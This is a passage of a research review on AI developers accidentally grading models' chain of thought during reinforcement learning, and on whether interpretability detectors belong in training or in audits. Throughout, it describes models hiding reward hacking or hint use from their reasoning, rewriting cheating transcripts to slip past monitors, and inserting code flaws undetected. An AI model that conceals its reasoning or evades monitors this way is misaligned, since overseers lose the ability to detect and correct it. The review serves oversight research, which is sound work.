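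OpenAI's researchers advised developers of frontier models not to put strong optimisation pressure on the models' written reasoning. They recommended leaving it unrestricted, even if that makes it unfit to show to users, and having a separate model summarise or clean it up. This advice is narrower than Mowshowitz's rule against training on any technique used to detect misbehaviour. The researchers didn't rule out light pressure, because it had made OpenAI's models more capable and better behaved, but they warned that developers would struggle to tell when a model starts hiding its intent.

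OpenAI adopted the advice as policy. Korbak, Carroll and colleagues described it as an "ongoing commitment" in a post announcing new tests of reasoning, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic followed a similar practice. In December 2025 it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its report on tests of the model, confirming that it still didn't train on the chain of thought. Both companies have since reported breaking the rule by mistake.

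### Accidental grading at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders in its reinforcement learning had been able to read the reasoning of the models they scored. These graders are language models whose scores contribute to the reward. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training samples. OpenAI discovered the problem when it ran a new automated system for detecting such grading on past training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that commented on a draft of the disclosure, assessed the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026).

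To test for harm, OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that couldn't, and found no clear difference. It also tracked a monitorability score it had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which measures how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. This score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

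OpenAI also described experiments that used reinforcement learning to put pressure on the reasoning. All but one applied this pressure to more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model. The experiments didn't change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

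### What an average score can miss

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. It estimated that the investigation removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about deploying these models. Its main remaining worry was an effect too narrow to change an average.

Suppose a model's reasoning mentions a wish for power in one of every 1,000 graded samples, and the grader lowers the reward only for those samples. The model could learn to stop mentioning this wish while the rest of its reasoning stays the same. If such cases made up one in 1,000 of the tests behind a monitorability score of 90%, missing all of them would lower the score only to 89.9%.

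Comparing graders might not reveal the effect either. Redwood suggests that two graders with slightly different prompts could disagree on 3% of samples even if neither sees the reasoning. That disagreement could hide an effect on 1% of samples.

Even a tiny share of a frontier training run may involve a lot of training. Redwood supposes that the run for GPT-5.4 Thinking covered ten trillion tokens. If 1% of the graded samples were affected, that would be 1.5 billion tokens, and if one in 1,000 were affected, it would be 150 million. Redwood thinks the affected part of the run plausibly exceeded the reinforcement learning in almost all the research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI treats the true scale as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check.

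Redwood put the chance that the grading had taught the models to leave misaligned goals or similar material out of their reasoning at roughly 3%. Even then, it expected the reasoning to reveal most attempts at harmful actions. The larger loss would be of early evidence that a model had such goals. OpenAI staff told Redwood that the one-in-1,000 scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood said the disclosure would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported its evidence selectively.

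### Accidental grading at Anthropic

Redwood had criticised Anthropic for similar mistakes before OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes three incidents. The first affected Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to keep the reasoning away from graders. In the second, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

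A separate error affected Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It gave the code that calculates rewards access to the models' reasoning, and that code sometimes passed the reasoning to a preference model, a type of reward model. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the error had affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected episodes came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

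Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 revised the estimate and added newer models. The table takes the report's figures from commentary by Mowshowitz, who describes them as lower bounds.

| Model | Episodes in which the reasoning was exposed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

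Anthropic acknowledged that it found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. It aims to bring the share below 0.1% with new controls, according to a news report on Webull.

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it thought some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets was plausible. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it believed the error had substantially damaged the model's monitorability. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than earlier models, so a worse result on this test would not by itself show that the grading was responsible.

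Redwood Research argued that Anthropic could have found the larger fault by checking exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the earlier error in Opus 4.6. For rare faults, Redwood proposed an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in many episodes and checks whether the reward changes.

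Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down considerably less of their thinking than OpenAI's do. He attributes much of the difference to Anthropic's training, but not mainly to these accidents. He suspects that the models don't separate their reasoning sharply from their answers, so training on the answers also changes the reasoning.

### Pressure that comes through the answer

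In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) penalised a property of the answer without ever grading the reasoning. They found that the property became rarer in the reasoning too, an effect they call feedback spillover.

The formula for the sampling term shows how it happens. Suppose a model writes reasoning c and then an answer a. The answer earns a task reward r and a penalty q for its wording. The gradient of the average reward is

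E[(r − q)·(∇log π(c) + ∇log π(a|c))]

Multiplying out the brackets gives a term −q·∇log π(c), which makes a piece of reasoning rarer if penalised answers tend to follow it. Training therefore reinforces harmless-looking reasoning, because it tends to lead to harmless-looking answers. Penalising answers can also affect the reasoning in a second way, because the same weights produce both. An update that makes answers look harmless can make the reasoning look harmless too.

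The researchers tested a remedy for each route. *Reward targeting* removes the term −q·∇log π(c), so the penalty no longer reinforces or discourages particular reasoning. *Mind and face* uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so updates to the answer model can't change the reasoning model.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B could reliably solve a puzzle only by reading the answer from the program that checked solutions. The researchers penalised the model for mentioning this in its output. After training, it still submitted the correct answer almost every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the program less often. Combining two remedies removed the penalty's effect on the reasoning and kept the reward high.

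In another setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions using a hint that contained the answer. Penalizing the model for mentioning the hint in its output made it mention the hint much less in its reasoning, even though it still used the hint. In this setting, each remedy lowered the training reward, and using both brought it close to zero.

The paper's third experiment shows a model changing its method rather than hiding anything. Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalized for writing the derivative in expanded form. The expanded form also disappeared from its reasoning. When a reader objected that the model had simply stopped doing what the penalty discouraged, the researchers agreed that this was not obfuscation.

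The figures are averages over ten runs, but the models were small, and the researchers designed the tasks so that the model needed the penalised behaviour to succeed. The results show that training on answers can make a model's reasoning less informative even if the developer never grades that reasoning. But the models left out only reasoning that they didn't need to write down, so the results don't show that such training can hide the steps of a difficult plan. Wehner and Fritz's training with a text classifier may have had a similar effect, making toxicity harder for probes to detect.

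### Predicting when grading does damage

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict which rewards will make reasoning less informative. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the reasoning text and a part that depends only on the final output. The output part determines what work the model has to do, and the reasoning part determines what it can write while doing it. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* summarises their paper on "aligned", "orthogonal" and "in-conflict" rewards.

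| Relation between the rewards | Definition | Example | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Reasoning that scores well can't describe the work that earns the output reward | A penalty for mentioning cheating when a high score requires cheating | Harder |
| Orthogonal | Some reasoning both scores well and describes that work accurately | A reward for reasoning in capital letters | None |
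| Aligned | Reasoning that scores well makes the model do work that improves the output | A reward for logically sound steps | Easier |

The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks, in which a model either inserted a backdoor into code or kept track of a series of coin flips. Monitoring became much less effective when the rewards were in conflict and remained effective when they weren't. On the coin task, a penalty on length conflicted with the output reward, and the model began to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence.

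This account resembles Nanda's condition for constraints on internals, since in both the danger comes from a task that rewards what the monitor penalises. It doesn't provide a number for borderline cases, such as a coding problem that the model can solve honestly only a third of the time. To classify the rewards, a developer also has to know what kind of work earns the output reward, which may be unclear in a large training run.

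In the accidents, a grader that judged answers and happened to see sound reasoning would usually have had no reason to penalise it. The conflict would arise only in the rare samples where the reasoning reveals something the grader would penalise but the model still benefits from doing, which is close to Redwood's scenario. The framework also assumes that the output reward does not affect how the reasoning is worded, but Drori and colleagues' results show that it may.

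### Light pressure and heavy pressure

Models normally reason openly, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that changing this took strong optimisation. In their experiments, rewards in conflict were consistently harder to optimise than the other kinds. This may explain why some earlier experiments found no hidden reasoning even though the rewards favoured it. It also fits OpenAI's finding of no clear loss after a brief accident.

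With more training, a model can recover some of the performance it lost to a penalty without becoming more open about cheating. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, an earlier note from Drori and colleagues' project, reports that runs of 10,000 episodes with a penalty from a judge solved 82.6% of problems on average, 11 percentage points less than runs without the penalty. One run continued to 40,000 episodes and solved 87%, while the judge's score for openly discussing the cheat in the reasoning fell to 0.05. This is a single run, but it suggests that a short experiment can overestimate how much performance a model loses by hiding the cheat.

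Anthropic found a similar difference without changing any weights. It asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of cheating so that a monitor would be less likely to flag them. When the model had one attempt, the monitor still flagged every type of cheating often enough for Anthropic to treat it as a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model reduced the flagging rate below that level for about 40% of the types. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard for the monitor because Anthropic doesn't train its models against it.

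The share of episodes in which a grader sees the reasoning is a poor measure of the pressure on that reasoning, because the grader may ignore what it sees. Redwood Research offers a rough rule based on how much the reasoning affects the reward. If the reasoning causes one ten-thousandth as much variation in the reward as everything else does, training on N samples should change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 samples whose reward depends entirely on it. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this rule, but says that frontier developers probably know much more about it. Under this rule, 1.5% of the samples in a very large run could put more pressure on the reasoning than all the samples in a small experiment.

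We also can't tell from the rule which parts of the reasoning will change first. Greenblatt expects grading mainly to affect thoughts that a model can act on without writing them down. Light pressure from grading could therefore remove a passing mention of a goal without affecting the steps of a hard calculation.

A brief grading error can also affect later models. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the oldest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains new models on the outputs of previous ones, so a new model may pick up habits that a faulty grader reinforced in an earlier model, even after the grader is removed.

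## Should interpretability tools be kept out of training?

OpenAI and Anthropic meant to avoid grading their models' written reasoning during training so that people could still rely on it when checking the models. Many AI safety researchers similarly want developers to use probes and other interpretability tools to audit finished models but never to train them. Others reply that audits based on these tools don't yet work well enough to justify ruling out training with them, which might make models safer.

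### The case for a held-out detector

The case for keeping interpretability tools out of training is similar to the case for having a test set. A network can memorise its training examples, so researchers normally hold some examples back to check whether it has learned the task. Similarly, if training penalises a model whenever a deception probe fires, the probe will rarely fire on the finished model, whether the model has become honest or has re-encoded the deception in a form the probe misses. A low score on a probe that played no part in training is better evidence of honesty, because training never rewarded the model for keeping that score low.

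*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes at length from Bronson Schoen's comment on Nanda's post. Schoen calls the held-out detector the "core load bearing idea" in the debate, because training on the activations leaves no deeper level to check.

If a probe is kept out of training, the model is not rewarded for evading it. But ordinary training can still change the model's internal representations, so an auditor may have to refit the probe with new labelled examples.

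### Discarding models instead of penalising them

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (March 2025), Matt MacDermott argues that developers can act on a detector's results without teaching models to evade it. In his example, a random idea from the developers' list of training ideas produces a misaligned model 90% of the time. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is easy to get around because every misaligned model that fails it has nearly the same weights as a misaligned model that passes.

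If the developers add a penalty for failing the test, training can turn a misaligned model that fails into a very similar one that passes. MacDermott therefore expects about 10% of the resulting models to be aligned, the same as without the test. If the developers instead leave the test out of training, discard any model that fails and try another random idea, the model they keep has a 50% chance of being aligned, because out of 100 models, nine of the ten aligned ones and nine of the 90 misaligned ones pass. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott presents the 10% for training with the penalty as a guess about what gradient descent would do.

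He compares the two methods to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Both test people by asking them to translate a sentence. Alice stops strangers until one can do it, and that person does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize, and the next passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT.

MacDermott was answering the view that developers who detect misalignment can only pause AI development or train against the detector. He considers a pause implausible and training against the detector doomed to fail. Developers could also discard the model, but the value of doing so depends on how common aligned models are.

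### How much a passed test is worth

The table shows what happens to 1,000 candidate models in an invented example, first if half of them are misaligned and then if 99% are. In both cases, a detector catches 90% of the misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| Misaligned at the start | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned share of those that pass | Models trained for each pass |
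|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 of 500 | 475 of 500 | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 99 of 990 | 9.5 of 10 | 91% | 9.2 |

A misaligned model passes 10% of the time and an aligned one 95%, so a pass divides the odds of misalignment by 9.5. Odds of 1 to 1 fall to 1 to 9.5, but odds of 99 to 1 fall only to about 10 to 1.

MacDermott accepts this limit. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely as a misaligned one to pass a detector, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. He suggests combining several detectors whose errors are independent. Seven detectors of this strength would multiply the odds of alignment by 128 and raise the chance to 56%, but seven detectors with independent errors may be hard to find.

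Discarding models is also expensive. According to *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, a company probably wouldn't discard many models if each training run cost $10 billion. At that price, developers in the table's second row would spend about $92 billion on average to get a model that passes, and it would still probably be misaligned.

A probe's output might not persuade a company to throw away even one such model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's behaviour is more likely than evidence from its internals to convince people to take expensive action. The essay also lists other uses for detectors, including studying how to remove misalignment by training against the detectors, which it says works better when they are more robust.

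### Why training changes the miss rate

The 9.5% figure assumes that the detector misses 10% of misaligned models. Developers would measure that rate on models not trained against the detector. Training against the detector favours whatever it misses, so the 10% rate no longer applies to models trained that way. The next table starts from the example in which half of the models are misaligned and assumes that the detector still wrongly flags 5% of aligned models.

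| Use of the detector | Misaligned before the final test | Misaligned models the detector misses | Misaligned share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to discard models | 50% | 10% | 9.5% |
| In training, which only hides misalignment | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| In training, with some real improvement | 20% | 50% | 12% |
| In training, with more real improvement | 10% | 50% | 5.5% |
| In training, which leaves few misaligned models but hides them all | 5% | 100% | 5.2% |

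The last two rows support *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, which argues that discarding models isn't always better than training with the detector. Training is safer if it lowers the odds of misalignment by a larger factor than it weakens the final test. If the detector misses every misaligned model after training, training must cut the probability of misalignment from 50% to below about 9% to do better than discarding.

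According to the reply, training might manage this because a test may be hard to fake early on, when the model is still weak, and the values a model acquires then may persist. Penalising failures at that stage could produce many more aligned models, even if a misaligned model could easily pass the same test later. The reply also questions how much MacDermott can conclude from the similarity between misaligned models that pass and those that fail. If the rest of the loss strongly favours the ones that fail, a small penalty for failing may not change much.

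Developers can't tell from the detector's output which row of the table applies, because models that have become aligned and models that have learned to evade the detector both pass. They would need evidence of misalignment from another source, such as a different detector or the model's behaviour.

### How retries bring some pressure back

In MacDermott's example, replacing models that fail doesn't weaken the test, because each new model comes from the same random process as the last. If developers discard 50 models before one passes, that model is no more likely to be misaligned than one that passed on the first try. He acknowledges that real validation is less random, because developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next. This can lead them to fit their methods to the test, though he says this is a much smaller problem in practice than training on the test.

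How much smaller depends on what the developers do after a failure. In the first example, 525 of the 1,000 candidates pass. Suppose that instead of discarding the other 475, the developers keep making small changes to each training recipe until its model passes, and that each change to a misaligned model's recipe has a 2% chance of making the model aligned and an 8% chance of only hiding the misalignment from the detector. Of the 450 misaligned models that failed, four in five, or 360, will then pass while still misaligned. With the 50 that the detector missed at first, 410 of the 1,000 passing models are misaligned, or 41% instead of 9.5%, even though no gradient passed through the detector and no reward depended on it.

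Failures can also show that the developers were too optimistic at the start. A commenter on MacDermott's post expects training ideas to succeed or fail together, because many will work if alignment is easy and hardly any will if it is hard. Suppose the developers think it equally likely that 50% or 99% of their models are misaligned. If the first model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is about 24%. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the chance that the sixth is misaligned is 77%. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but five failures are much more likely if alignment is hard.

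*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends using failures to work out which training ideas are bad, instead of picking another idea from the same list. This seems sensible when the developers learn something general about why an idea fails. If they only learn which changes stop the alarm, they are doing the same thing as the developers who kept adjusting their recipes.

### Mowshowitz's rule

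Mowshowitz makes no exception for accurate detectors or light penalties. His rule also covers indirect uses of a monitor, so even discarding a model counts as applying some pressure. But he doesn't tell developers to ignore audit results, which would make audits pointless. He calls the pressure available from a monitor "precious" and advises developers to use it wisely, which suggests saving it for decisions such as whether to release a model.

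His rule puts the whole burden of proof on anyone who wants to train with these tools, and it is unclear what evidence would be enough. In small experiments, refitted probes have mostly kept working after training. But a supporter of the rule can answer that these experiments used known behaviours and labelled examples, which developers won't have when a capable model hides something they haven't thought of.

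Byrnes accepts the rule for today's language models and thinks a proposal has to explain why training wouldn't push the model towards defeating the tool.

### Nanda's case for research

Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* takes no position on whether frontier developers should train on internals, but says that refusing to find out would be a clear mistake. Some goals may be much easier to specify with internals than with outputs. For example, developers may want a model to do the right thing for the right reason, and not only because it has noticed that someone is testing it.

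He also doubts that there is a working audit to protect. In February 2026 he wrote that he didn't trust any existing lie detector. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, and he considered the uses described there "experimental and non-load-bearing". He thought probes for detecting misuse were the only important application that researchers had demonstrated. This weakens the case for the rule for now, but a tool that is too unreliable for audits today could improve, and developers may want it to still work on their models then.

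Nanda thinks the research carries little immediate risk, partly because using model internals in a frontier company's training system would be a "massive pain". A commenter disagreed, estimating that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying", but still expected companies to avoid the extra complexity unless the gains were large. If the commenter is right, frontier companies could use published research in training much sooner than Nanda expects.

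Nanda thinks the risk to audits also depends on what the training is for. He guesses that using a model's internals to train it to write tidier code or adapt to a user's language would do little harm, since auditors aren't looking for those concepts. He worries more about training against reward hacking, one of the uses safety researchers find most attractive, because it might make deception in general harder to detect.

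Schoen and Nanda disagree most directly about the burden of proof. Schoen expects companies to use any method that helps with capabilities or deployment unless someone has shown that it hides misbehaviour. He calls this "a completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof" and wants evidence of a held-out detector that the training hasn't compromised. Nanda replies that showing that a method hides things from a tool would be easy, and that he would probably give the project to a junior researcher. He thinks critics must also show either that the method fails at its purpose or that the tool it breaks is important.

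### Goodfire and its critics

Goodfire wants to make interpretability a normal part of training. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath, calls this approach "intentional design". The aim is to see what each training example would teach a model and then choose which of those lessons the model learns.

The essay gives the example of a text in which someone solves a maths problem while talking like a pirate. Goodfire splits the gradient from this text into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can label. Some parts would improve the model's maths and others would make it talk like a pirate. A developer could train on the maths parts and leave out the pirate parts.

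Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. McGrath says that better algorithms exist and that they avoid fighting gradient descent. The essay doesn't describe them, but it names concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering among the methods that inspired them, and both have had mixed results in other researchers' tests. The example also shows that avoiding this can be hard, because the model needs pirate talk to predict the words of the training text, even though it doesn't need it to solve the problem. Ordinary training on that text will therefore keep rewarding the model for learning to talk like a pirate.

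A commenter on Nanda's post believed that Goodfire planned to sell frontier developers help with training on model internals, and objected because those developers need interpretability as a test held out of training. The commenter couldn't see how else Goodfire's investors expected to make more than $1.2 billion in future profits.

Nanda doubted that this was the plan. He argued that there are only about five potential customers, and he didn't expect a frontier company to pay more than about $25 million for work it could reproduce itself. He thought companies that fine-tune open models were more likely customers. The commenter was relieved but wanted to see who the customers turned out to be. But Nanda's argument is about Goodfire's income. If frontier companies can easily copy the methods, they could use them in training without paying Goodfire.

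In its essay, Goodfire accepts that the conflict with auditing is real and says that any solution would need extensive testing before anyone used it near a frontier training run. This puts the burden of proof on the method's developers. Goodfire doesn't say who outside the company would judge the tests.

### Separate detectors for training and audit

Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and auditing with another. Tools used in training must take little compute because they run throughout, while an audit happens once and can be slow. McGrath suggests using tools such as sparse autoencoders in training, and using activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model's internals only in the audit.

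*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, extends this idea to every measure of good behaviour, including judges of a model's outputs and reasoning. It argues that developers need to know more than whether they used a particular detector in training. They also need to know how often the detectors they kept for the audit fail on the same cases as the ones they trained with.

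The effect can be large. Suppose that training against one detector leaves half of the models misaligned but able to evade it, and that a second detector missed 10% of misaligned models before the training. If the two detectors' errors are unrelated, the second still misses 10%, and 9.5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If the second detector misses 60% of the models that evade the first, that share rises to 39%. Developers who had tested the second detector only on models from before the training could not tell the two cases apart.

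The evidence on real detectors is mixed. Wong and colleagues' held-out judges lost accuracy along with the judge used in training, while Jiang and colleagues' activation detector kept working after the model was trained against a word-frequency classifier. A held-out detector is probably more useful if it works differently from the one used in training, but McGrath notes that the most successful interpretability tools so far all rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts. He therefore has more hope for flexible tools such as activation oracles.

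Researchers could measure this overlap directly by training against one of several detection methods and recording how much worse the others become at catching the misbehaviour that remains. This would measure the overlap only for misbehaviour they had planted or could otherwise identify.

The April post is open to training with every detector if they are different enough. It cites an Anthropic experiment, *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, which trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put flaws in code without a monitor noticing. When trained against a monitor that saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design more sophisticated flaws. When trained against a monitor that also saw the reasoning, it used the reasoning to argue that the flaws were harmless. When trained against both monitors at once, it couldn't use its reasoning to get more flaws past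 them.

This suggests that two different monitors can be much harder to evade than either one alone. But the experiment tested only one model and one amount of training, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had rewarded the flaws themselves. Developers who train with all their detectors have none left to check whether a stronger model has learned to evade them. The post says that it may be very important to keep some detectors out of training, and that anyone who tries the approach should gather evidence about their own version of it.

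It also recommends responding differently to different kinds of misbehaviour. If a detector finds sloppy work or cheating on tests, developers could write down the general principle the model broke and train the model to follow it, instead of penalising whatever triggers the detector. If they catch a model secretly working against them, they should probably not deploy it.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a LessWrong review from July 2026, argues that the answer depends on whether the model can get its reward honestly. A developer who uses interpretability tools in training on this basis therefore has to show that honest behaviour gets enough reward in the real task, which is harder to establish in a large training run than in an experiment.

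### Auditing the earlier model

Another compromise, from the reply to Mowshowitz on the Alignment Forum, is to audit a copy of the model saved before any training that uses interpretability tools, and to trust the trained model no more than that copy. The audit keeps its original miss rate because the copy was never trained against the detector.

However, the gain from the later training may be small. In the example where half of the models are misaligned, the audit removes 450 of the 500 misaligned models before the training begins. The detector missed the other 50, so a penalty based on the same detector will probably do little to correct them. The training would help more if it used a different tool, or if developers went ahead with models that had failed the audit. But developers who went ahead with those models would be relying on the training to fix a known problem, and they could no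 longer use the detector to check whether it had worked.

An audit of the copy also cannot detect problems that appear later. If the developers then train the model on new tasks, it may learn misbehaviour that the copy never had.

### No further capability training

The same reply's ban on capability training during or after this stage is meant to prevent that. The order matters, since later fine-tuning on harmless conversations undid the improvement in one of Libon and colleagues' models.

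But the restriction rules out much of what developers want these tools for. Models learn to cheat on tests while learning to code, and the experiments that reduced cheating used their detectors during that stage. A developer who waited until the end would have to remove a habit the model had already learned. The restriction would also apply to every later update, including those unrelated to safety.

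A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests avoiding the conflict by training the model's instructions instead of its weights. An automated process rewrites the instructions to improve the model's performance. When it finishes, the developers read the instructions and accept them, edit them or start again. The model has to understand the instructions to follow them, so the process favours clear ones, although the commenter concedes that very capable models might follow instructions that people can't interpret. If the developers start again each time they notice something bad, they also select for instructions in which they don't notice anything bad.
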